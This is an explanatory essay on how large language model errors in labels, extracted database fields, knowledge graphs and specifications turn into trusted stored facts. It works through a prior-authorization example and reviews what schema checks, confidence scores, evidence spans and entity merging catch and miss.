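# Model errors in labels, databases, graphs and specifications that other software trusts

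## How a model's answer becomes a stored fact

Organisations use large language models, which are programs that take in and produce text, to turn documents into structured artifacts. These are outputs in a fixed form that other code can read, such as a label, a database field, a link in a graph, a rule or a formal specification. A hospital may use a model to extract diagnoses from doctors' notes, and a research group may use one to sort a million news stories by topic. Ordinary software then works on the result, usually without access to the original text.

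Demand for such data predates the models. Espeland and Stevens (2008) described three decades of growing public and governmental demand for numbers about social life in *A Sociology of Quantification*. Getting such numbers from most documents meant paying people to read them. Models have made the reading cheap, and Qian and Ge (2026) warn in *From Output Quality to Auditability* that model-made artifacts now enter scientific and organisational work faster than anyone can check them.

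The simplest artifact is a label. In annotation, a person or a model assigns a text, image or record one label from a fixed set, such as "complaint" or "not a complaint". In extraction, the model reads a document and fills in the fields of a schema, which is the list of fields, types and allowed values that the output must fit. The result is a record, typically one row in a database.

A knowledge graph stores statements as links between items, and a link can be wrong even when both items are right. In an invented example from Qian and Ge, an AI agent reports that its method scored 58.1 on a mathematics benchmark, a gain of 5.8 over an older method's 52.3. Both scores are correct, but the methods ran on different versions of the test, so the comparison is worthless.

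Formal specifications and rules state in logical or programming notation what a system must do. If one of them is wrong, a proof checker can still correctly establish that a program satisfies it.

### From a patient chart to an approval

In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe a design in which a language model writes the code for a workflow once, and the code then runs without the model except for narrow tasks such as reading notes. They recommend it partly because they think it makes decisions auditable. A small example in their appendix covers most of the path from text to decision. It handles prior authorization for GLP-1 agonists, which doctors prescribe for diabetes and for weight loss. Prior authorization is the approval that a US health insurer requires before it pays for certain treatments.

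The workflow starts from a text called `patient_chart_summary`, which a person or program has already condensed from the patient's chart. Suppose one patient's summary reads "mother has type 2 diabetes; A1C 6.1 in March, possible early diabetes, repeat in three months; BMI 28.4; no earlier weight-loss drugs." A1C measures average blood sugar over the past few months. This patient's result is below the usual diabetes threshold of 6.5 percent, and nobody has diagnosed the patient with diabetes.

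The model reads the summary and sets `has_t2d_diagnosis` to true, the A1C to 6.1, `bmi` to 28.4 and `has_step_therapy_failure` to false. (In step therapy, an insurer requires patients to try a cheaper treatment first, and failure means that treatment did not work.) Only the first value is wrong, an understandable error because the summary mentions type 2 diabetes in connection with the patient's mother.

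At this point the answer is still a string of characters. A parser, code that splits text into typed values, turns the characters "true" into a Boolean, a value that can only be true or false. The record is now schema-valid, which means it fits the schema, whether or not its values are correct. The code also checks whether the A1C is within a plausible range and would send a value outside it to a human reviewer, but 6.1 is within the range.

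Then the rule runs. It is deterministic code, meaning code that always gives the same output for the same input, and it has four possible paths:

| `has_t2d_diagnosis` | `bmi` | `has_step_therapy_failure` | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| true | any | any | approve |
| false | 30 or more | true | approve |
| false | 30 or more | false | deny |
| false | under 30 | any | deny |

Because the Boolean in the first field is wrong, the patient lands in the first row. With the right value, the same request would have landed in the last row and been denied.

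The resulting approval looks well founded. The code returns the status "approved" with a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes as the reason, and it logs the decision and the version number of the logic. Somebody who looks up the case next year will find a sensible criterion, a reason that matches it and a rule that ran as designed. The decision also has traceability, meaning that this person can tell which input and which line of code produced it. The input was `true`, and the line was the one that tests the diagnosis. The rule uses the field as ground truth, meaning a value that the system treats as correct whether or not it is.

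How much harm a wrong value does depends on the rule that uses it. A patient with a BMI of 34 and a failed earlier treatment gets the drug whatever diagnosis the model records. But the code tests the diagnosis first, so a wrong diagnosis could put a false reason on file. The A1C doesn't affect the decision once it passes the range check, so misreading 6.1 as 8.1 would not have changed the outcome. In a system that keeps the record, the 8.1 would do no harm until another program used it, for example to select patients for a diabetes clinic.

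### What a field leaves out

The summary contained the phrase "possible early diabetes". A Boolean cannot record "possible", "early" or the plan to repeat the test in three months. The value `false` is also ambiguous. It could mean that a doctor ruled diabetes out or that nobody mentioned it, and the rule treats both cases the same way.

The stored value also loses its context. In the printed specification, the A1C field is named `current_a1c`, but the code that Trooskens and colleagues show reads a field called `a1c`. The discrepancy is small and the listing is illustrative, but someone who later finds a column named `a1c` can't tell whether the number dates from last month or from five years ago.

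The stored fact also leaves out the model's uncertainty. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, so `true` may have had a probability of 0.99 or 0.55. The parser keeps only the word. An organisation could store the probability too, which would help if it proved a decent estimate of how often the model is right, but somebody would have to test that. Even then, a reviewer could not tell from 0.55 whether the low probability came from a smudged abbreviation or a sentence about the patient's mother.

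Builders of expert systems, the rule-based AI programs that preceded today's models, had the same problem. In *A framework for heuristic reasoning about uncertainty*, Cohen and Grinberg proposed that a program keep endorsements, explicit records of the reasons for believing or disbelieving a hypothesis. They also wanted rules for ranking these reasons and carrying them from one inference to the next. They compared this to a bureaucracy, where work moves to the next stage only after an official endorses it.

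Present-day pipelines have simpler equivalents. An evidence span is the passage of the source document from which a stored value comes. Provenance is the record of a value's origin: source, model, prompt, date and reviewer. If the words "mother has type 2 diabetes" had been stored with the value `true`, a reviewer could have spotted the mistake in seconds. Such records can save a lot of time. In the benchmark case that Qian and Ge invented, checking two configuration entries against each other reveals the bad comparison in about three seconds, while rerunning the experiment takes roughly 40 minutes of processor time and only confirms the figure of 58.1.

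In *Communicating Uncertainty*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, Baruch Fischhoff observes that when human experts don't tell decision makers how strong or shaky the evidence is, the decision makers have to guess. The approval rule doesn't include even a guess, so it treats a `true` at 55 percent confidence the same as a `true` at 99 percent.

### Uncertainty absorption

James March and Herbert Simon named the general pattern "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations* (1958), a founding text of organisation theory. It happens when someone draws inferences from evidence and passes on only the inferences. Their simple example was the editing that turns questionnaires into printed statistical tables. A reader of the tables can check whether the figures are consistent with one another, but can do little else to judge them and must mostly trust whoever did the editing.

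In *Evolving Reactions*, an essay on the book sixty years later, Weick (2019) names as a favourite its remark that the reification of an organisation's concepts is "particularly noticeable in uncertainty absorption". To reify a concept is to treat it as a thing. A doctor diagnoses a patient on a certain date and on certain evidence, sometimes provisionally, but `has_t2d_diagnosis` records the diagnosis only as a property that the patient has or lacks.

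Organisations seem to need uncertainty absorption. Weick also quotes the organisation theorists Bakken and Hernes, who hold that people must turn processes into nouns to make sense of them, and that seems right. An insurer that reread every chart at every step would be too slow to pay claims. March and Simon were concerned with where the absorption happens, because everyone at later steps depends on it. In the GLP-1 workflow, it happens at the extraction step, which is a narrow task to a programmer but contains most of the medical judgement.

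A colleague who doubts a clerk's entry can phone the clerk and ask what the chart looked like. Asking a model in the same position again produces a new answer, which may or may not reflect whatever led to the first one. People who work with the same clerk for years also learn which mistakes to expect, but somebody has to measure a model's mistakes.

### Random and systematic error

Two figures largely describe how accurately a model fills in a yes-or-no field. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model marks positive, and specificity is the share of false cases that it marks negative. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests, 2,000 of them from patients with a diabetes diagnosis, and the model has a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 97 percent. The model finds 1,900 of the diagnoses, misses 100, and wrongly marks 240 of the other 8,000 patients as diabetic. The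 database then contains 2,140 diagnoses, about 11 percent of them false.

With $p$ as the true share of positive cases, the general formula is

$$\text{false share of positives} = \frac{(1-p)(1-\text{specificity})}{p\cdot\text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity})}$$

The result depends heavily on $p$. If only 500 of the 10,000 patients have a diagnosis, the same model with the same error rates produces 475 correct positives and 285 false ones, so that more than a third of the stored diagnoses are wrong. Its overall accuracy is 97 percent in both cases, to the nearest point. (Real extraction can be a good deal worse: on a test set of scanned invoices, a model from late 2025 matched 80 percent of the key fields exactly in the trials that Trooskens and colleagues ran.)

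These figures don't show whether the errors have a pattern. Random errors are unrelated to the kind of case. If a model misreads BMI by about one point, upward as often as downward, the average over 10,000 charts will be off by only about a hundredth of a point. That average is accurate enough for most statistical uses, but a patient whose BMI of 29.6 was recorded as 30.6 still has a wrong record.

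A systematic error recurs for the same kind of case, so it does not average out. Suppose the 240 false diagnoses all belong to patients whose charts mention a diabetic parent, and that the model gets every such chart wrong and no others. Specificity is still 97 percent overall, but it is zero for patients with a diabetic parent and 100 percent for everyone else. Another 10,000 requests with the same mix would add 240 more errors of the same kind. An analyst who used the database to study whether diabetes runs in families would find a strong correlation, partly created by the model's errors.

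The usual way to check a model's answers is to have people carefully and independently label a random sample of cases, called a reference sample, and then compare their labels with the model's. A reference sample of only 200 requests would contain about five of the 240 false diagnoses. That is enough to show that errors exist, but a reviewer could easily miss that all five charts mention a parent.

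Replay, which means running the same recorded inputs again to see whether the output changes, is a poor substitute because it catches only errors that come and go. A model that mistakes "mother has type 2 diabetes" for the patient's own diagnosis will probably do so again on the second run, so replay won't detect the error.

### What storage does to an error

When a model gives a wrong answer in a chat window, only the person who asked the question reads it, and that person can see how the answer hedges and may disbelieve it. Once the answer is stored in a database, many programs can use it, as can people who never asked the question.

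If an insurer keeps the fields extracted for the patient with the diabetic mother, a nightly job might copy `has_t2d_diagnosis` into a reporting database. An analyst then joins that table to the pharmacy records by patient number, and the patient appears in a list of diabetics on GLP-1 drugs. A manager counting members with diabetes for a budget includes this patient, who does not have it. Nobody reassesses the diagnosis at any of these steps, even if everyone is careful, because copying, joining and counting require only the value and the patient number.

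The copies also start to look like corroboration, because three databases that agree on a diagnosis seem stronger than one, even when all three values come from a single reading of one summary. When the prescription comes up for renewal a year later, a reviewer cites the earlier approval. The new chart summary may contain the line "on GLP-1 for type 2 diabetes, approved last year". The model reads the summary and fills in `has_t2d_diagnosis` as true, which the text now supports.

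## What format checks catch and what they miss

In the drug-approval example, a parser and a range check both worked correctly but let a false diagnosis through. Systems that write a model's answers to a database commonly use four controls: constrained decoding, parsing, type and range checks, and retry on failure. Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) warn in *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* that people who don't distinguish between such controls end up treating a valid format as a sign of accurate contents.

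### How a model fills a schema

Constrained decoding acts while the model writes, by changing its probabilities for the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. As Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) explain in *ExtractBench*, the provider first compiles the schema into a grammar that tracks how far the output has got and which tokens may come next. Software then blocks all the others. If $A$ is the set of permitted tokens, the model chooses from the new probabilities

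$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{s \in A} p(s)} \quad \text{for } t \in A, \qquad p'(t) = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose a model filling in a Boolean field assigns a probability of 60 percent to "unclear", 30 percent to `true` and 10 percent to `false`. The schema permits only `true` and `false`, so the software blocks "unclear", which raises the probability of `true` to 75 percent and hides most of the model's uncertainty.

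The parser comes next and rejects broken syntax. This check matters most when developers only describe the schema in the prompt. Ferguson and colleagues gave 35 PDF documents to six models from late 2025, and 103 of the 210 attempts produced no valid output. In 41 cases the reply was empty, in 31 it had a stray comma, in 9 it broke off partway, and in 22 the document exceeded a length limit. These failures are a nuisance but fairly harmless, because no record reaches the database.

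Type and range checks then test each value. In an example query from *Semantic Integrity Constraints* (Lee, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a pattern accepts a patient's date of birth only in year-month-day form, and the query computes the patient's age from that date. The pattern rejects a thirteenth month, but it accepts 1957 as the birth year of a patient born in 1975, and the computed age is then wrong.

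Range checks can test whether data is physically plausible. *BatteryLake* (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026) describes a pipeline that collects public data on battery aging and checks it against 26 rules. One rule requires a battery to discharge between 95 and 105 percent of the charge it took in during each cycle. Zhu and colleagues say that such physical rules catch mistaken units and reversed signs, which a schema accepts. A voltage of 3.6 recorded for a 3.7-volt cell would break none of the rules, though.

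When a check fails, the program usually asks the model again. Lee and colleagues' system lets the user limit the number of retries and choose whether to cancel the whole query, drop the record or continue with the faulty value if the last one fails. Retrying favours answers that pass the check. A model that first reports an A1C of 61 and then one of 6.1 may have reread the chart or may have just moved the decimal point to pass the check, and the stored record doesn't show which.

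| Step | What it prevents or catches | What still passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constrained decoding | broken syntax, unknown field names, values outside a fixed list | any permitted value, true or false |
| Parsing | broken or cut-off syntax, empty replies | a tidy list with half its rows missing |
| Type and range checks | text in a number field, impossible dates and quantities | any plausible wrong value |
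| Retry | failures that another check has reported | a second wrong answer in an acceptable form |

### What enforcing the format does to the values

Constrained decoding should prevent stray commas, but when Ferguson and colleagues repeated their whole experiment with it switched on, valid output fell from 51 to 37 percent. Most of the drop, 26 of the 30 lost outputs, occurred because the providers' systems would not compile the schema for résumés. On the other documents the effect was mixed. GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements fell from 87 to 70 percent, while its pass rate on research papers rose from zero to 32 percent.

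When a schema does compile, enforcing it can create a more worrying problem by turning errors that would have stopped the pipeline into wrong values that it stores. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 models, mostly small open ones, on extracting data from 995 synthetic workplace emails. When the schema was enforced as well as included in the prompt, complete failures fell from 1,597 to 18, but wrong or superfluous values rose from 14,171 to 20,652, and the number of fully correct records fell slightly. One mid-sized model went from 433 fully correct records to 364, and every faulty record it produced under enforcement contained a wrong value.

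*The Constraint Tax* (2026) reports an extreme case with small models. Two ways of requesting a tool call gave 100 percent valid output, but the one with a hard schema was 43.5 points less accurate when executed. In another test, applying the constraint later or including a field for the model's reasoning recovered much of the accuracy. The paper recommends that operators track how often outputs are valid but wrong, because parsers and validators pass all of them.

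The loss may mainly affect small models. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026), enforcing the schema for three larger models changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. So enforcement need not reduce accuracy, but there is little sign that it improves it much.

Formatting also depends on the software around the model. Shapiro and colleagues ran five business tasks through six Python set-ups, all using the same model. Three set-ups produced nearly perfect formatting, and the other three did far worse. Automatic scorers flagged many errors even in the valid outputs, particularly in extraction and in questions about company policy, but people have not yet reviewed those flags.

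### Errors that fit the schema

Ferguson and colleagues classify a field as present if it holds a value, null if the output explicitly marks it as empty, and missing if the output leaves it out. Comparing these states with the document separates two errors that a single accuracy figure would merge. The model may omit a field whose value the document gives, which loses true information, or invent a value that the document doesn't give, which adds false information that later programs will use.

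When a schema requires a field but permits null, a model that overlooks a value will write null, just as it should when the field on the form is blank. A later reader can't tell which happened. Benchmarks also differ in how they treat missing fields. A second, unrelated *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) counts a missing field as null.

The simplest error that format checks miss is a wrong value. In one meeting transcript from Singh and colleagues, the participants set a target market of people aged 15 to 35, but a model recorded "25 to 35". Someone would have to check the transcript to notice the error.

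Zhang and colleagues name invented values and missed checkboxes as the characteristic failures on dense forms with many blanks. A model can draw an invented value from background knowledge. Zhu and colleagues, for example, worry that a model might guess a battery's chemistry from the name of the dataset. Such guesses will often be right, which makes the wrong ones harder to notice.

Sometimes a model records a real value that belongs to something else, as with the diabetic mother in the drug-approval example. Zhang and colleagues describe utility bills with separate numbers for the electricity and gas meters, invoices that list vendor, customer and account numbers, and regulatory forms on which an official has written corrections next to the filer's entries. A format check can do little here because both the right and wrong values have a valid form. Searching the document for the recorded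 value won't help either, because the wrong value also appears there.

Models omit far more from long documents. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9 percent on documents of up to ten pages, 27.9 percent on documents of more than fifty pages, and 1.5 percent on tables of over a thousand rows. The models mostly read the rows correctly but stopped early and closed the list as though it were complete. A parser would catch a list that broke off in the middle of a row, but it would accept a complete-looking list of 300 creditors even if the document named 8,000.

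Truncated input has the same effect. If a program shortens a patient's chart to fit a model's input limit and cuts off the page on allergies, the model can return "none mentioned" for allergies, which is correct for the text it received. The provider limits in the first *ExtractBench* were safer because an overlong PDF produced a refusal, which someone would notice.

### Why a blank field gets an answer

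If a schema requires a date and does not permit null, constrained decoding forces the model to output a date even when the document has none. Even without constrained decoding, prompting for the value of a named field suggests that the value exists.

Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, checks for errors by giving GPT-4o two different prompts. The first, the Hunter, asks for the value of each field, and the model tends to invent values for blank fields. The second, the Mapper, asks the model to scan the document and list the relevant values it finds, and the model tends to overlook inconspicuous ones. If the Hunter returns a purchase order number and the Mapper doesn't, the number is suspect. If they return different numbers, at least one is wrong.

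Kumar tested the idea on invoices, where GPT-4o got about 26 percent of the fields wrong. A classifier scored each field using signals from the two prompts and others, such as how readable the scan was. A randomly chosen correct field outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 91.1 percent of the time without the Mapper and 92.8 percent with it. Guessing would give 50 percent. With the Mapper, a separate measure of the errors that remain when a system accepts only its most confident answers fell by about a third.

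So the second prompt helps, but the experiment doesn't show how strong the pressure to answer is, because Kumar assumed that pressure in the design and never varied it. A direct test would run the same blank forms through two schemas, one that permits null and one that doesn't, and count the invented values under each.

### How often the values are right

Singh and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of format with accuracy, testing 21 models on 5,000 text records built from Wikipedia passages, 209 document images and 115 meeting recordings. The models received only transcripts of the images and recordings, so the results don't depend on how well a model processes images or audio.

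The best value accuracy, meaning the share of values that exactly match the reference answer, was 83.0 percent on text, 67.2 percent on images and 23.7 percent on audio. A different model led each time. GPT-5.4 ranked first overall: 99.3 percent of its outputs passed the format check, 79.8 percent of its values were correct, and 46.9 percent of its records were correct in full. (The last figure leaves out audio, where hardly any model got a whole record right.)

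This scoring is strict in some ways. "United States" counts as wrong if the expected answer is "American", and a list of correct names in a different order loses points for every name out of place. GPT-5.4 scores 86.9 percent on a softer measure that gives credit for shared words, so perhaps a third of its apparent errors are differences in wording. The researchers also switched off reasoning, the intermediate working that models can write before they answer, wherever the provider allowed it, because companies often run extraction that way. This probably understates what the models can do.

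Outputs that fail the format check also score zero for their values, which exaggerates the differences between models. GPT-OSS-20B, the lowest-ranked model, averaged 66.7 percent over all records but roughly 79 percent over those that passed, close to GPT-5.4's figure. The researchers' company, JigsawStack, has a commercial interest because it sells extraction tools, and its own model came sixth.

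Newer systems do better, though on a different test. Zhang and colleagues evaluated 14 of them in June and July 2026 on 370 business documents. Codex with GPT-5.5, a coding agent that can write and run programs, scored 93.6 percent. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 scored 87.1 percent, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which answered in a single call, scored 79.8 percent. The top score, 95.6 percent, went to a product of LlamaIndex, the company that built the benchmark.

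The scores of 80 and 95 percent, a few months apart, are not directly comparable, because the second *ExtractBench* ignores the order of lists, accepts different ways of writing a date and gives credit for a correct null. Its reference answers for many real documents also come partly from machines. If several extraction systems agreed on a value, it became the candidate answer, and a reviewer settled the disputed ones. An error that all the systems share could therefore end up in the answer key, and a tested system would score a point for repeating it. Still, the improvement on long documents seems too large to be an artefact of scoring. On those tables of over a thousand rows, Claude Code reached 87.8 percent, while every model that answered in one call stayed below 10 percent.

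### From fields to records

An accuracy of 98 percent per field sounds excellent. For a record of 20 fields with independent errors, the chance that all 20 are right is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67,$$

so a third of the records contain at least one error. In a database of 10,000 such records, 4,000 of the 200,000 values are wrong, and they affect about 3,300 records.

Errors are rarely independent, though. A blurred page spoils many fields at once, and a model that misreads a table's header can put a whole row of values in the wrong columns. With the same 98 percent accuracy per field, the 4,000 wrong values could fill every field of 200 records, leaving 98 percent of records perfect, or fall in 4,000 different records, leaving only 60 percent perfect.

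Errors are less of a problem when they cluster in one record. A record with 20 wrong values probably looks strange, and a range check or a customer may well catch it. A single wrong value looks more trustworthy because the other 19 values in the record are correct.

The average can also hide one bad field. If nineteen fields are 99.9 percent accurate and one is 62 percent accurate, the average is 98 percent, but only about 61 percent of the records are fully correct. If the bad field is the diagnosis and the good ones are names and addresses, the average is almost useless for judging the decisions that follow.

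Partial credit also hides errors. In the tests by Tenckhoff and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 0.96 per field, but only about 52 percent of its records were entirely right, though they averaged just six or seven values. If errors were independent, about 90 percent of values would be exactly right. The higher score includes credit for near misses and correct field names. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) sensibly recommends reporting how many whole objects are right as well as the accuracy per field, and breaking the errors down by type.

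### Evidence spans

Some pipelines require evidence for each value. In the battery pipeline, the model must supply a word-for-word quotation or state that the source doesn't give the value. A program then searches the source for the quotation and rejects the value if it isn't there. This check is deterministic, takes little compute, and catches cases where the model invents both a value and the sentence to support it.

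Zhu and colleagues' formal definition requires the quoted passage to entail the value, but their string search checks only that the passage exists. "Mother has type 2 diabetes", quoted from a patient's summary, would pass as evidence that the patient has the disease. So would the fragment "type 2 diabetes", which a model could lift from a sentence that rules the disease out. They also acknowledge that the check can't detect errors in the source. They give no error rates for the extraction step, so it is hard to say how many bad values get through.

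Lee and colleagues suggest using constrained decoding to force the model to copy from the source, so that every quotation would be genuine. This seems to have a drawback, because a fabricated quotation is useful evidence that the value is fabricated too. A model that can only copy will attach a real passage to an invented value, and a search for that passage in the source will succeed.

For a human reader, the location of a passage matters almost as much as its wording. Zhang and colleagues counted a value as grounded only if it was correct and the system pointed to the right place. The best system scored 84.9 percent when it had to point to the right page and 46.4 percent when it had to point to the right words. The second test requires a fairly exact box around the words, so some failures may be near misses that a reader could still use. The general-purpose models and coding agents scored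 zero because they don't return locations by default, even though one of them, Codex, got 93.6 percent of the values right.

### Permission to abstain

The simplest remedy for invented values is to let the model leave a field blank. Zhu and colleagues forbid their model to fill gaps from general knowledge, even when the answer seems obvious, and they accept that this leaves more fields empty. They then use a second pass to look for the missing values in the research paper that accompanies the dataset.

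Letting a model leave fields blank reduces invented values but increases omissions, and format checks can't determine whether the result is an improvement. A model that left every field blank would invent nothing, but it would be useless. Developers therefore need to count unnecessary blanks as well as invented values, which requires documents with known answers.

The code that reads the model's output also has to handle the blank. In Python, a condition treats a null as false, so an approval rule that only tests `has_t2d_diagnosis` would treat an unknown diagnosis as no diagnosis. To preserve the difference, a programmer must write a separate branch for the unknown case, which could send the request to a person.

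### Confidence scores

On Kumar's invoices, the model's probabilities predicted its errors only weakly. Ranking fields by the average log-probability of their tokens put a correct field above a wrong one 70.5 percent of the time. Asking the model to rate its confidence did about as well, at 69.2 percent. Asking the same question five times and counting how often the answers agreed reached 74.4 percent. With a cut-off at the midpoint of the scale, all three methods accepted nearly every field, including the wrong ones.

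Kumar attributes the errors to the scanned documents. If a scan turns an 8 into a 3, the model may copy the 3 with complete confidence, because its probabilities are based on the text it received. A classifier that used only signals about the scanned text reached 89.6 percent, slightly better than one trained on the model's probabilities.

The full system accepted 80 percent of the fields. Of those, 99.1 percent were right, compared with 73.3 percent of all fields. The gain is impressive, but the test had only 267 fields. About two of the 214 accepted values were wrong, so the true error rate among accepted values could plausibly be as high as 3 percent. Kumar used only GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

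Zhu and colleagues give a formula for choosing a cut-off. If the system accepts a share $c$ of the values, with an error rate $r$ among them, and people correct the rest, the final error rate is $r \times c$. With Kumar's figures, that rate would be about 0.7 percent. The calculation assumes that the reviewers make no mistakes and that new documents resemble the old ones.

A confidence score is least reliable when the text is clear but the model misunderstands it. Because the Hunter and the Mapper are prompts to the same model, both could read a legible line about the patient's mother having diabetes and attribute the disease to the patient. Their agreement would then raise the score of a wrong value.

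### Semantic integrity constraints

Databases have long enforced integrity constraints, such as a rule that every order must refer to an existing customer. Lee and colleagues propose extending these constraints to the meaning of model outputs. A user would write them into the database query, and the system would decide how to enforce them, when to retry and what to do after a failure.

The main example is a query that looks for hospital patients who are likely to have sepsis. One constraint requires the extracted laboratory results to appear word for word in the patient's record. Two others require the summary of the patient's history to agree with the record and to leave out test results. A fourth requires the reasoning behind each sepsis decision to be sound. The system would also check by default that each extracted text is relevant, so that a patient's social history doesn't end up in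 the field for medical history.

Ordinary code can check the word-for-word requirement, just as it can check data types, lengths and ranges. Lee and colleagues call such constraints completely reliable, which is fair if it refers only to the condition as written. Laboratory results copied exactly from last year's admission would meet the requirement, even though the query is for this year's.

The constraints that come closest to testing whether a value is true, such as agreement with the record and sound reasoning, mostly need another model as judge. The judge will miss some violations and report some that aren't there, and Lee and colleagues say that measuring either error rate requires human labels. They also warn that these rates can change with the data and with earlier steps in the query. Their paper proposes a design but reports no measurements, so nobody yet knows how many wrong values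 such constraints would stop.

A constraint can also fail without stopping the query. If the user has set the system to continue after the last retry, the faulty value passes through the rest of the query and the system flags the resulting row. A program that copies only the value into another table loses the flag.

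## Databases and knowledge graphs: how one wrong entry spreads

As the drug-approval rule showed, the harm that a wrong value does depends on the code that uses it. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, give a definition that helps here. For a question $Q$ about a table, let $E$ be the set of cells that contain errors and $D(Q)$ the set of cells whose values can affect the answer. The critical cells are those in both sets:

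$$C = E \cap D(Q)$$

A misspelt surname in a patient's record affects a search for that patient but not a count of diabetic patients. The same database can be good enough for one query and useless for another, and the people who fill it rarely know which queries will be run.

### Filters, sums and joins

A filter keeps only the records that meet a condition. In the earlier example of 10,000 insurance requests, the model missed 100 diabetes diagnoses and invented 240. A nurse who phones everyone on the resulting list of diabetics will soon discover the 240 invented diagnoses, but the 100 patients whose diagnoses were missed won't get a call because the filter left them off the list.

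Filters can also distort statistics. Reichenpfader, Appiagyei and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction*, used a model to extract data from 24,588 abstracts about patients with sarcoma, a rare group of cancers. The model gave a maximum tumour size for 2,578 abstracts, but the parsing rules rejected 1,354 of these answers, so the reported median of 7 cm is based on fewer than half of them. The rules did not convert units. If they dropped sizes given in millimetres, which doctors tend to use for small tumours, the true median is lower. The paper reports the number of rejected answers, but many users of such data would never see it.

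An error in one entry changes a sum by the full size of the error. Suppose an insurer pays 1,000 claims of \$900 each, and a model loses the decimal point in one of them and records \$90,000. The total rises by about 10 percent, from \$900,000 to \$989,100, while the median stays at \$900. A query for the largest claim is worse, since it returns only the wrong entry.

A join combines rows from different tables that share a key, such as a patient number. If a result needs one fact from each of three tables, and each fact is right 95 percent of the time, the chance that all three are right is

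$$0.95^3 \approx 0.86$$

when the errors are independent. With ten facts it is about 60 percent. Dependence between the errors can help, but it can't hurt much in the case of three facts: the result is right 95 percent of the time if the errors always coincide and 85 percent if they never do.

Joins can also duplicate records. If a model has created two entries for one patient, a join on the patient number returns each of that patient's prescriptions twice, and any spending total computed from the result counts them twice.

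Inference rules go further and add new facts. For example, a rule may treat a subsidiary of a subsidiary as a subsidiary too. Suppose a model reads a news story and wrongly records company B as a subsidiary of company P. If B has 30 subsidiaries and P has four parent companies above it, the rule connects 31 companies to five, which makes 155 false statements. The rule derives 154 of them from the model's one error. Because the rule is correct, auditing it alone won't reveal the problem.

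### How a model builds a knowledge graph

Building a knowledge graph with a model usually takes three steps: finding the entities in a text, naming the relations between them, and merging duplicates. In *All Relations Lead to Rome* (2026), a model first tags entities such as "Augustus". It then uses the tagged entities and the passage to extract triples, which are statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Augustus ruled the Roman Empire". Ordinary code then merges all entities with the same title.

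When a system extracts entities in one step and the relations between them in a second, it can't relate an entity that the first step missed to anything. *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (2026) compared this two-step extraction with a single step that produces whole triples. The two-step method had an F1 score of 23 percent, and the single step had 26 percent. F1 combines precision (the share of extracted items that are right) with recall (the share of true items that are found). The paper suggests that errors passed from one step to the next may outweigh the benefit of specialised steps, but a three-point gap is weak evidence for that.

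Naming the relation seems to be the hardest part of extracting a triple. *KGCQual* (2026), a method for scoring extracted triples, found it to be the main weakness of every system it compared. *GraphMERT* (2025) reports that a language model building a medical graph chose relations because their names resembled words in the text, even when their defined meanings were different. The model also produced the same malformed triples from many passages, so the error was systematic.

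A relation can also point the wrong way. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), a research agent recorded that the misrepresentation of LGBTQ+ people in Middle Eastern and North African media worsens legal barriers for transgender people. Evidence it found later showed that the barriers cause the misrepresentation. Mistakes like this were rare. Of 6,014 triples, 2.4 percent were faulty, and most of those were only loosely supported by the source. That figure doesn't count relations the model missed.

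*Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction and Robust Evidence Retrieval for Indian Knowledge Systems* (2026) warns that merging entries that share an alias can fuse different meanings of a word, while merging cautiously can leave one entity split into several. It adds that merging relations can detach them from the passages that support them.

### The accuracy of a very large graph

The largest recent test is GPTKB 2.0, which Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) describe in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*. Its 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities come from GPT-5.1's memory instead of a set of documents. The program starts from one entity, asks the model for facts about it, and repeats this for every new entity in those facts. The run took 70 days and cost about \$7,000.

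People checked 200 random triples from the graph against the web and judged 94.5 percent true and 2 percent false. The rest were plausible or implausible but not settled. If 2 percent of the whole graph is false, it contains about 770,000 false triples. But this estimate is based on only four false triples in the sample, so the real number could be from roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million.

Merging was less accurate. The pipeline was wrong in 9 of 100 sampled cases where it merged two different names into one entity. It was also wrong in 11 percent of its merges of relations and 13 percent of its merges of classes, which are types such as "film" or "city".

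These errors are still less serious than those caused by treating every distinct name as a separate entity. A version of the graph built that way listed 365 members of the Eurozone, while GPTKB 2.0 lists 30 and the true number is 21. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining excess to confusion between countries and their governments. Anyone who used either graph to compute an average per member state would get a wrong answer, even if every fact about the listed members were true.

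### One false link between two clusters

Programs that merge records usually compare them in pairs and then assume that if A matches B and B matches C, A also matches C. Suppose a database holds 40 records of one company and 25 of another, all correctly grouped. The two clusters contain 780 and 300 pairs of matching records, 1,080 in all. A single false link joins the clusters and adds

$$40 \times 25 = 1{,}000$$

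false pairs. The share of correct pairs drops from 100 to 52 percent.

The false link may not look like a mistake. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) describes three records for a restaurant called Sakura Sushi. One has a Portland address, one has a Seattle address, and the third has only the name. The third record contradicts neither of the others, so the matching program scores it 0.91 against the Portland record and 0.88 against the Seattle record. The program merges all three without ever comparing the Portland and Seattle records with each other.

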